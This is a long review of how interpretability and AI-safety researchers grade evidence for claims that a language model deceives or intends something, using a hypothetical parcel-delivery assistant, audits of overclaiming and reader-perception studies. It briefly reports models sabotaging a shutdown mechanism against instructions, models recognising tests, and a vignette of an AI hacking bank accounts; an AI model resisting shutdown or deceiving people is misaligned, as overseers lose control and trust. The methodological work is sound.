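The idea of levels comes from medicine. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (OCEBM) publishes a hierarchy of kinds of evidence, and another medical system, GRADE, separates the effect that researchers observed from their certainty about it. Gupta and colleagues' levels have no counterpart to GRADE's certainty. "Behavioural" describes the kind of claim, which can be well or poorly supported. In one of their experiments, language models judged how many of a fixed set of model outputs were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile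 to what people want. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. They also examined DeceptionBench, a set of tests for deception whose makers report 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to determine what was true. So a report should give the level and, separately, the uncertainty, and the checklist that accompanies the levels includes both.

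Gupta and colleagues number the levels from 1 to 3 but say that the levels are relative to the claim and do not form a hierarchy. A study can show that a signal causes false messages without first showing that the messages harm anyone, and each kind of evidence can be the right one for some purpose. Their checklist conflicts with this somewhat, because claims at higher levels must also meet the requirements for lower ones. The conflict is small in practice, since any study should meet most of those requirements anyway, such as defining the behaviour and reporting the number of trials. But the numbers look like a ranking, so a report would do better to write "causal-mechanistic" than "level 3".

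If a signal is active but no one has intervened on it, the evidence fits none of the levels neatly. The signal is not behaviour, and under the checklist, probe accuracy and active features do not count as causal evidence. The closest match is the descriptive form of a behavioural claim, in which the engineer states that the signal exceeded its threshold in 112 of 10,000 chats under these conditions.

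### Downgrading a claim

The scheme's most important rule applies to claims whose wording implies intent or an internal mechanism. If such a claim has no causal-mechanistic evidence, readers should treat it as unsupported, and its authors should restate it at a level they can support.

Gupta and colleagues discuss a study in which some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow shutdown. The study presented this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. A downgraded claim would drop only the explanation and still report that the models prevented shutdown at a certain rate under certain instructions, which is worth knowing.

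Papers sometimes drop a claim that their own tests fail to support. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for features that were active when a small language model, GPT-2 Small, failed at a simple task. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. One feature stood out because its average activity differed by 2.93 standard deviations between failures and successes. But ablating the feature did not restore the model's accuracy, a simple classifier on the raw activations predicted failure as well as the 100 best features did, and repeating the experiment with five random seeds produced a different top feature. The paper drops its original mechanistic explanation and reports the finding that held up, which is that changing the word for the object being given changed accuracy by more than 80 percentage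 points.

The downgrade rule is less reliable for claims about intent, because the causal-mechanistic level includes two different kinds of evidence. One is an intervention showing that some factor produces the behaviour. The other is behaviour that keeps tracking an objective when the incentives change, and only this kind has much bearing on intent. The engineer's ablation result is of the first kind, so the engineer could honestly write "causal-mechanistic evidence" at the top of the report and "the assistant deceives customers" below it, although nobody has tested what the messages were for. Gupta and colleagues do say that the evidence must suit the claim, but a reader who sees only the name of the level won't know which kind the engineer has, so the report should specify it.

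The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching a model's internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to settle whether it has them. If they are right, it matters even more to test how the model's behaviour responds when the incentives change, and the causal-mechanistic level can include such tests.

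### Verdicts in five tiers

Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026, has a more elaborate scheme for grading how well established a claim is. The scheme was designed for claims that some component of a model performs some computation. It draws on GRADE, and the site's *Verdicts* cites GRADE's four grades, from high to very low, as evidence that named steps are more useful than a continuous score. The parcel examples in this table are invented.

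| Tier | What it requires beyond the tier before | In the parcel story |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined concept, a testable prediction and a measurement | The signal is strongest on misleading texts |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than a random control does | Ablating the signal makes false messages rarer |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, affects it more than other behaviours, and does so consistently | Adding the signal produces false messages and little else |
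| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds in new conditions | A second method, with different weaknesses, finds the same signal |
| Validated (within scope) | A complete account, which has predicted a new result correctly | Every step from the customer's question to the false message is known |

Two other verdicts are not part of the sequence. "Underdetermined" means that several explanations fit the evidence about equally well, and "disconfirmed" means that the evidence contradicts the claim.

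A claim's weakest kind of evidence sets its tier. If the engineer's detector gives different readings each time it is retrained, the claim remains "proposed" however dramatic the ablation result. For the same reason, the framework does not give a single score. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* compares two findings, one with excellent causal evidence from one setting and another that has moderate causal evidence but holds in two model families. An average could give both the same number, and readers would not learn that the first needs replication and the second needs better experiments.

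Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on sparse autoencoders applies the framework to labelled features and places them, as a class, between "proposed" and "causally suggestive". It objects that researchers often support a label with the same passages they derived it from, which is circular. A fairer test would check something the label predicts but was not derived from, such as whether steering with the feature makes a model's outputs more deceptive. Even then, researchers often steer at five or ten times a feature's typical strength.

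Every verdict must also come with a statement of its scope in a fixed format, set out in Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty*. It names the model, the task, the conditions of the experiment and whatever remains untested. The engineer's might read:

"We tested the shop's current assistant on one delivery chat, rerun 200 times per condition. We ablated one signal and used one random direction as a control. We did not test other chats, other models, or whether the assistant makes the false claim when the customer can see where the parcel is."

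This is probably the most useful part of the framework because it takes four lines, does not require agreement about tiers, and shows readers that a test of intent is missing.

The tiers themselves are not ready to serve as a standard. The site names no author, and there is no sign so far of an accompanying paper or of other researchers using it. Its pages also contradict each other. "Triangulated" ranks above "mechanistically supported" in *Verdicts* but below it in Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*. The latter also states that no published paper has yet reached "validated", but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* lists two findings that have. A report that called its evidence "triangulated" would therefore have to define the word.

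### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to state the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal conclusion, but they propose no grades. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions because, when they hold, the data single out, or identify, the effect. Economics papers are expected to name them early so that critics know what to attack.

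In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. If it does, they often conclude that the patched part normally produces the behaviour. This assumes, among other things, that the patch does not activate another pathway that is usually inactive. Makelov and colleagues patched what seemed to be the direction for a known feature and got the expected change, but activating a direction at right angles to it produced the same change. Getting the expected change therefore did not show that the patched direction normally produces the behaviour, a point Lin and Liu sum up as "Validation is not identification." The size of the effect would not have revealed the problem.

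They ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, report a test, show how the result would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain what would remain of the conclusion if an important assumption failed.

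One of the engineer's assumptions is that ablation removed the misleading-text signal without disturbing anything else that affects delivery messages. The comparison with ablating a random direction offers some support, but ablating another meaningful signal, such as one for apologies, would be a stricter control. If the assumption failed, the engineer could still say that this edit makes false messages rarer, but could no longer attribute the drop to the misleading-text signal.

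Other proposals overlap with these. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, wants researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data, which would make it harder to fit an explanation to the result afterwards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to check an explanation against a list of guidelines. In a toy example, the explanation met most of the guidelines but gave no evidence that the result would hold with a different random starting point.

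### Two audits of published papers

Joshi and colleagues measured how often interpretability papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, working with human oversight, read the papers and recorded two rungs of the causal ladder for each claim, the one its method could reach and the one its wording implied. Under the codebook, "correlates with" implied association, "mediates" implied intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" all implied the counterfactual rung. A claim had a gap if its wording implied a higher rung than its method could reach.

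Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Most of these were one rung too high. Typically, researchers had intervened on some components and then called them "the circuit", as if no other set could do the same job. In 12.4% of claims the gap was two rungs, typically because researchers had trained a probe and then written that the model "encodes" the concept. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so shortage of space does not seem to be the cause. Papers about practical applications had gaps in 35% of their claims on average, compared with 64% for papers that searched for circuits.

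The figure depends heavily on who does the coding. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, reclassified all the claims from a fixed prompt, their gap rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims, almost 12 percentage points fewer than in its first attempt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.66 on the rung of the method but 0.56 on the rung of the wording, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Agreement among language models is weaker evidence than agreement among people who were trained separately, because the models learned from much the same texts and could make the same mistakes. People had a modest role. They defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, in which 84% needed no correction.

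A more basic difficulty is that researchers disagree about what their verbs mean. The codebook puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. By the checklist, a probe result reported with "encodes" would have no gap. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* also permits the word for claims about what a model represents. Joshi and colleagues tested part of this problem by no longer counting the gap in 12 claims where it rested only on a conventional verb or on "the", which lowered the rate to 47.0%. They acknowledge that this makes "roughly half" sensitive to the coding rules. They also warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, because it measures what a reader could take from the words, not whether the experiments were sound.

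In Lin and Liu's much smaller audit, one person read ten papers that the researchers had picked to cover four kinds of method. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the causal claim. Five offered a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so partly. The four papers that did not discuss their assumptions at all are a more important finding than the lack of dedicated sections, since nobody had asked interpretability researchers for such a section.

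An extension to 30 papers adds little on this question. Two people coded the papers using only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue. They found no section on identification assumptions in any of the 30, but they could not tell from an abstract whether the full paper had one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26. The extension is better evidence about abstracts, which are all that many readers see. Depending on how the researchers settled the coders' disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 treated a measure of success as if it established a cause.

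Neither sample was random, and Lin and Liu say that theirs cannot show how common the problem is. Together, the audits make a good case that well-known papers often use causal language that their methods don't support. Neither audit has a separate count of claims about intent, so they don't show how often papers overstate it. Writing "the circuit" where the evidence supports only "a circuit" is a much smaller mistake than reporting that a model lied when the evidence shows only that a feature was active.

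### One claim under three schemes

The claim "The model recognised that it was being tested" is useful for comparing the schemes. Gupta and colleagues quote nearly the same words from a 2025 paper as an example of a story about a model's thinking that needs independent evidence. Suppose the evidence is Anthropic's measure of test awareness for Claude Opus 4.6, which was higher in many evaluations than in ordinary use and tended to fall when researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

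Gupta and colleagues' rule requires a weaker claim here, because "recognised" describes an internal process and these results don't show that any such process affected what the model did. The researchers could instead report how often explanations of the model's activations mentioned testing. But the level of evidence depends on the claim being made, and the same study also contains causal evidence for a narrower claim. Gupta and colleagues count a prompt's wording as a possible cause, and the researchers found that changing the wording changed the measure. The study therefore gives some support to the causal claim that "test-like wording raises our measure of test awareness".

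Mechanistic Validity would first require a definition, since noticing a benchmark's format is not the same as suspecting a trap. If the claim is that the model suspects a trap, the best verdict is "underdetermined", because the alternative that Šekrst and Geld raised, that the model merely responds to artificial-looking prompts, would explain the results about as well. The framework calls for an experiment that would separate the two explanations. Researchers could, for instance, compare how the model responds to two prompts. One would be a student's real request for help with a textbook exercise, which looks like a test, and the other a casual message that is actually a test. The weaker claim that some signal distinguishes tests from ordinary use would count as "proposed", because it is defined, testable and measured, but these results don't show that removing the signal changes the model's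 behaviour.

If the authors mean only that activations differ between tests and ordinary use, Lin and Liu's protocol lets them meet its requirement by calling this an association. If they mean that the model behaved well *because* it recognised the test, they must list the assumptions behind that conclusion. For example, if they support it by steering the model towards test awareness, they have to assume that steering changes the model's estimate of the chance that it is being tested, and doesn't simply act as a new instruction. The protocol doesn't judge whether the claim is true, so a paper that stated this assumption clearly would comply even if the assumption later proved false.

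The verdicts differ because the first scheme covers the wording, the second the evidence, and the third how open the authors are about their reasoning. An author could satisfy all three with one sentence: "The activations contained information that distinguished tests from ordinary use, but we have not shown that the model used it."

### Objections to stricter standards

The most serious objection is still that waiting for strong evidence could be catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell on how calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. Such delay might be a bigger problem for deceptive AI than for other risks, because deceptive AI is unprecedented and hard to measure, so a field that waits for clean measurements will systematically neglect it.

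Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify action but not strong wording, and they apply this to documentation, outside evaluation and incident reporting as well as monitoring. For example, suppose that pausing the shop's assistant costs £1,000, and that leaving a deceptive assistant running would cost £50,000, all of which a pause would prevent. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of deception exceeds 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2%. The manager can therefore act on a 5% suspicion without the engineer having to report it as anything stronger.

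This reply is convincing about the wording of reports. The scheme's list of decisions is more open to the objection, because it links functional evidence with regulation. A legislator could read that link as a condition and refuse to regulate until someone had shown an effect on people, which is what Casper and colleagues fear. Gupta and colleagues call the links indicative and say the right threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger. Anyone who reproduces the list should include that qualification.

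Strict standards might also discourage exploratory work. Many discoveries begin with a strange transcript or an unexpected feature, and researchers who had to rule out every alternative explanation before publishing might never report them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that proposes five dimensions for judging interpretability methods, acknowledges that testing all five could be impractical for large studies and that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. Gupta and colleagues would let researchers publish early observations as long as they label them exploratory. This seems easy to do, since the label takes one sentence and researchers already know whether they set out to test a hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues also argue that a paper with a narrow claim and a stated rung contributes more than one whose language implies stronger evidence than it has.

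Reviewers could also use tiers as grounds for rejecting papers. Gupta and colleagues say they intend their levels as a shared vocabulary and not for gatekeeping, but they can't control how reviewers use them. Lin and Liu, by contrast, want major conferences to add their protocol to the checklists that authors complete on submission. They foresee that authors might respond with boilerplate and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, which would give reviewers more work. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that authors can avoid the requirement if they describe their results without causal language. Many authors would presumably do so, which would be an improvement if they also stopped implying causes. However, "the deception feature lit up just before the false answer" has no causal verb but still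 suggests that the feature caused the answer.

Mechanistic Validity tries to reduce the pressure to overstate results by treating a partial verdict as normal. It describes a "causally suggestive" result as a real finding that authors need not inflate to publish. Whether this works depends on reviewers and editors, who have often preferred stronger claims.

All these schemes rely on readers forming more accurate beliefs when they see a level, a tier or a list of assumptions. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Lin and Liu tested this on readers, and the gaps that Joshi and colleagues counted are a language model's estimate of what the words could suggest to someone. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the engineer's finding with or without the words "behavioural evidence only" and asking how likely it is that the assistant meant to deceive the customer. They would also need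 a version with strong evidence and a matching label. If the labels lowered people's estimates by the same amount in both cases, they would have made readers more doubtful but no better at telling strong evidence from weak.

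## What do readers conclude, and do hedges change it?

A manager may read the careful label, the error rates and the statement of scope in the engineer's report and still conclude that the assistant lied. Testing whether better wording can prevent this requires experiments on people. Several research groups have tested how descriptions of AI change what people believe about it. None of their experiments showed participants a finding about a model's activations, so applying the results to interpretability reports involves some extrapolation.

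### Machines, tools or companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, ran the closest experiment. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The middle section presented models as machines, explaining how they produce text; as tools, covering the tasks they suit; or as companions, with agency and intentions of their own.

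Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The researchers used the pattern of ratings to sort the capacities into three categories. "Having intentions" fell into the category they called emotional, along with having free will and holding beliefs. The table's third column averages the machine, tool and no-video groups.

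| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional, including intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

The companion video's effect can't be due only to viewers repeating what they had just heard. The video mentioned five of the capacities, including intentions, and some viewers may have been repeating those, but the effect remained when Chen and colleagues left all five out. They repeated the test nine months later with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, including intentions, and found much the same effect. Half a point is a modest change, though, and even the companion group rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

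People who watched the machine video attributed about as much of a mind to language models as people who watched no video. This suggests that neutral wording avoids adding to readers' impression of a mind but doesn't remove the impression they already have, so a dry description may not stop them from seeing intent.

But the evidence for that pessimistic conclusion is weaker than it looks. Ratings for emotional capacities started so low that a video could hardly reduce them. Ratings for cognitive capacities could have fallen much further, but those capacities included "doing computations" and "remembering things", and learning how a model works is no reason to stop believing that it computes. The survey also asked about language models in general. A manager who has just read a false message about a parcel probably starts with a much higher estimate of intent, which leaves more room for a mechanical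 description to lower it.

People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 on the seven-point scale), although the two groups' ratings of mental capacities did not reliably differ. This less prominent result is more worrying for calibrated judgment, because five minutes of general information gave viewers little evidence about the minds of language models. A detailed interpretability report might also raise readers' confidence, whatever it contains.

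In the second study, Chen and colleagues also measured behaviour by having participants answer eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. For example, one answer included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is completely banned. Overall, the videos did not reliably change how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. But viewers of the machine video agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They agreed with its consistent answers about as often as everyone else did.

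The mechanical description seems to have made people a little more alert to contradictions without changing their beliefs about minds. For the shop, that alertness might be more valuable than a change in belief, because a manager will learn more by checking the warehouse records than by only revising an opinion about the assistant's character.

### Changing only the words

Unlike the companion video, an engineer who writes that "the assistant decided to reassure the customer" makes no claim about what language models are, and may not notice using a human verb. Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar alone could encourage readers to see an agent, because a verb like "says" normally has an intentional speaker as its subject. Two studies tested such wording while keeping the content roughly constant, and both found little or no effect.

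For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited excerpts from published articles to make them more or less anthropomorphic. For example, a passage about how nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" instead used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them" in the less anthropomorphic version. Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. Before and after reading seven or eight pages, they answered questions about topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans might lose control of it. The analysis covered 815 people, including a separate group who read warnings about catastrophic risks.

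The researchers compared the two wordings using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means the results are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. With the data for both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

For language models alone, the results were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, weakly supported an effect on one, and was inconclusive on five. The inconclusive outcomes included how responsible people held the AI itself for harm and how much they feared losing control of it. These two outcomes are the closest to intent, so the study gives little guidance on what writers of interpretability reports would most want to know.

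After a single session, people who read about catastrophic risks came away with a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. They caution that effects too small for their study to detect could matter if millions of people read such language for years.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) measured trust by asking 954 people to compare pairs of fictitious products, such as two apps for diagnosing illness. One product in each pair was described in human terms and the other in neutral terms. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants picked the one described in human terms 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

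Products described as if they could think or know things attracted 56.5% of the choices in the first round, but 49.8% in the second, when the researchers gave that wording to different products. The original products, rather than the wording, may have caused the higher figure, so the first round alone doesn't show that saying a machine "knows" things makes people trust it.

Neither study measured whether people thought an AI had intended anything, and trust is a poor substitute for that measure. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who saw models presented as companions thought the models had more of a mind, but trusted their output less, than people who saw them presented as tools.

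A feature's label probably also influences readers more than the wording changed in these two studies, but this is an inference from how the sentences work, and no result here confirms it. Hou and colleagues varied phrases such as "how they think" and "the mechanisms behind them". Both refer to the same unexplained process, and a reader can skip over either. In "a deception feature was active", the word "deception" is the finding, so replacing it with "misleading-text" changes the engineer's claim.

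### Who chose the harmful act

People respond much more strongly to facts about what an AI was told to do. In the central story of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user asks an AI to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. The first 50 participants blamed the AI far more than the user (78 against 45 on a scale from 0 to 100). They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the loss (80 against 42) and better able to foresee it (68 against 38).

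Carro and Lagnado then varied who had chosen the hacking, with about 160 new participants. The table gives the average blame in each version.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money and specifies hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both, in order to gain influence | 73 | 49 |

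The gap between the AI and the user was 0.96 standard deviations in the first version, which is large by psychology's usual standards. In the other two versions, the gap was in the opposite direction, at 0.48 and 0.44 standard deviations. Knowing that the user had ordered the hacking reduced the AI's share of the blame by more than a third.

The similarity of the last two rows is more surprising. Participants blamed the AI equally whether it wanted power (the third version) or had only the harmless goal the user gave it (the second). Perhaps they assumed that any AI that chooses a criminal method must have meant to do harm, so an explicit motive would add little. The foreseeability ratings fit that reading, because foreseeing a loss means having something like a belief about it. In the first study, 26% of the written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability.

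But blame does not require intent, since people are also blamed for accidents they cause by carelessness. Another 18% of the explanations mentioned that the AI had broken a norm, and some participants may have cared only about that. Carro and Lagnado also found that when the human and the AI swapped roles, people consistently treated the human as more of a cause, even for the same action, so they don't simply treat an AI as another person.

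This result applies fairly directly to the parcel report, because these participants, like the manager, were reading about something harmful that an AI had done. If the shop had ordered such messages, a report that omits the instruction would probably lead readers to blame the assistant for the shop's decision. Including the instruction takes one sentence and may affect readers' judgment more than any choice of label.

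### People who know how it works

People may still see a model as an agent after they understand how it works. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, adding features such as long-term memory and timers that run the model when nobody is using it. Nine described their companion as a romantic partner.

One participant had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her AI companion searched for the school's website, which moved her. When the interviewer asked whether it made a difference that a program had triggered this, she replied that "waking him up was programmed", but that what he did next was his own decision. Another participant, who had set up a monitoring system for her companion, said she knew that AI has no consciousness but still experienced hers as more like a being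 with a soul.

These women knew about the timers and files because they had installed them. They saw autonomy in whatever the mechanism didn't account for. Nearly every explanation of a model's behaviour is incomplete, including the engineer's. When the engineer ablated the misleading-text signal, the assistant still made the false claim in 22% of runs. A reader could accept every number in that report and still suppose that the assistant chose to lie, at least in those runs.

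The interviews show that someone can know the mechanism in detail and still see an agent. Freire and colleagues suspected this when they warned that knowing a system is computational may not stop people from responding to it as a mind. The interviews can't show how common this is, because Feng and colleagues looked for people who had sustained relationships with their companions, and so were bound to find people who experienced an agent. A manager reading about a delivery assistant has no such attachment.

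### Does evidence from inside seem more convincing?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with explanations that mention the brain. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) gave people explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations offered a reason for the finding, and the bad ones merely restated it. Some versions included an irrelevant statement about the brain, such as a claim that scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. The brain statement made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts.

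The effect has been replicated, but it is small and varies a good deal between experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the neuroscience gave a higher rating than about 60% of those who didn't. The effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72, so some experiments will find no effect or the reverse. Journals also appear to have published positive results more readily than null ones, which would inflate the average.

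Expertise seems to protect people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested 430 people online and found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. Among 887 biology and biochemistry students tested in the classroom, adding the neuroscience lowered the rating of a good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2, though the classroom test used only one finding.

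Pictures of brains appear to influence readers less than words about brains do. Michael (2013) combined a well-known experiment on brain images with ten new ones and concluded that a brain image has little or no effect on whether people agree with an article. If the same is true of AI, a colourful plot of a model's activations should be less likely to mislead readers than the text beside it.

Research on explanations gives reason to expect a similar effect from descriptions of a model's insides. In a study cited by Väth and colleagues, people preferred explanations in several sciences that referred to a more basic level of detail, even when the detail was irrelevant. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained. "The assistant misled the customer because its deception feature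 was active" could be such an explanation. If the feature is active on most misleading text, the second half of the sentence restates the first half in technical language.

However, *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015) concludes that the bias is specific to neuroscience and may come from a common belief that the brain is the best explanation of the mind. If so, it would affect only those readers of interpretability findings who think of a neural network as a kind of brain. The word "neural" may encourage some readers to think this way.

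Even if the effect carries over, it may have little influence on judgments of intent. Bennett and McLaughlin found that neuroscience had a larger effect on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on jury verdicts or ratings of how convincing an argument was. A judgment about whether the assistant lied is closer to a verdict. Similarly, *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* describes neuroscience as having a modest effect on how much free will people attribute to someone with an addiction. Most likely, readers will feel they understand the assistant better than they do, and a few will become more certain that it lied.

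### "May", a number, or "this does not show"

Engineers can hedge in three ways to limit what readers conclude. They can write that the signal *may* indicate deception. They can give a number, such as "at least five out of six alarms are probably false". Or they can add a denial, such as "this does not show that the assistant meant to deceive the customer".

"May" is the least informative hedge because it is equally true of a 2% chance and a 90% chance. Readers have to guess the probability, and a manager who already suspects the assistant will presumably guess high. With the numerical hedge, the manager can calibrate to a probability of at most about 17% that a flagged message is deceptive. But people can misread the number, especially if it is a false positive rate given on its own.

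Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as researchers sometimes worry it will. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

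The experiments are good evidence that a numerical hedge reduces readers' trust only slightly, but much weaker evidence that hedges prevent false conclusions about intent. They used facts and figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, where the uncertainty is about the size of a number. The manager could trust the engineer entirely, accept that the signal was active in between 100 and 120 chats, and still infer from the word "deception" that the assistant had a motive.

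A number also can't express all the uncertainty about the parcel, because nobody has measured how often a false message serves one of the assistant's own goals. A denial is the only honest hedge about intent unless someone tests for such a goal.

A hurried reader may remember "This does not show that the assistant meant to deceive", a statement about the evidence, as "the assistant did not mean to deceive", a claim about the assistant that the engineer has no grounds to make. The manager would then avoid an unjustified accusation but be reassured without evidence. The engineer can reduce this risk by also saying which test has not been done.

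A denial might also fail because it makes readers think about the idea it denies. Some who read "this does not show that the model has feelings" may later remember the idea and forget the "not". Readers may also wonder why anyone bothered to deny it. If a head teacher announces that there is no evidence the caretaker stole the money, people who had never suspected the caretaker may start to.

The evidence gives this worry only limited support. If reading about an AI in mental terms had a large immediate effect, Hou and colleagues should have seen it across their outcomes, because their anthropomorphic articles referred repeatedly to what models think and decide. People can also think of an idea without reading the word for it. Viewers of the companion video credited models with capacities that the video never mentioned. The manager will very likely think of lying when they see a false message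 about a parcel, whether or not the engineer denies that it was a lie.

The interviews by Feng and colleagues suggest a different way for a denial to fail. The woman who spoke of a soul said in the same remark that AI lacks consciousness, yet her impression remained. Some readers may likewise be able to repeat a disclaimer accurately and still think of the assistant as a liar. This is only one person's account, and it describes a long relationship rather than a response to a disclaimer. It shows that someone can acknowledge that AI lacks consciousness and keep the impression of a soul, but it doesn't show that disclaimers usually fail.

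Whether denying intent gives readers a new idea probably depends on the label. A reader who sees "a deception feature was active" already has deliberate deception in mind, so denying it can do little further harm. A reader who sees "the misleading-text signal was active" might not think about motives until the engineer mentions them. Even with that label, a report about a false message to a customer should probably mention intent, because most readers will be wondering about it.

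A denial may work better when it comes with another explanation of what happened. Carro and Lagnado did not test denials, but their participants blamed the AI much less when they learned that the user had chosen the method. The engineer could add that the signal also appeared in 30% of honest chats in which customers accused the shop of fraud. This would give the manager another possible explanation, whereas "this does not show intent" alone leaves the false message unexplained. But presenting an innocent explanation as likely without evidence for it would be as misleading as the original label.

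### An experiment with the engineer's report

An experiment that tests how readers respond to different levels of evidence could also test labels and hedges. The engineer's report would call the signal either "deception" or "misleading-text", and would include a "may", a number, a denial or no hedge. Pairing each combination with weak and strong evidence would produce 16 reports. Participants should estimate the chance that the assistant meant to deceive the customer and also say whether the message was harmful, because blame and intent are easy to confuse.

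If the label has an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, similar to the average effect of irrelevant neuroscience, the researchers would need about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need about 2,000 people just to test whether a particular hedge works differently on weak and strong evidence, assuming that difference is also 0.25 standard deviations. They should also ask the same people again a week later, because some will have forgotten the "not" in the denial by then, though most will still remember the parcel.

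## What happens to the hedges once a finding reaches the press?

The shop's manager has the engineer's full report, but most people who hear about an interpretability finding see only a headline, a post or a short summary. A hedge can help them only if it appears there. In July 2026 Anthropic published a technical paper, a summary for general readers, posts on X and a video about the same experiments. Comparing these with the news coverage shows where each hedge weakened or disappeared.

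### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper, looked for concepts that Claude was in a position to put into words. With their method, the Jacobian lens, they estimate which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if an activation changed slightly. For a single text, the answer is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. They average it over 1,000 texts:

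*J* = average of ∂*h′* / ∂*h*

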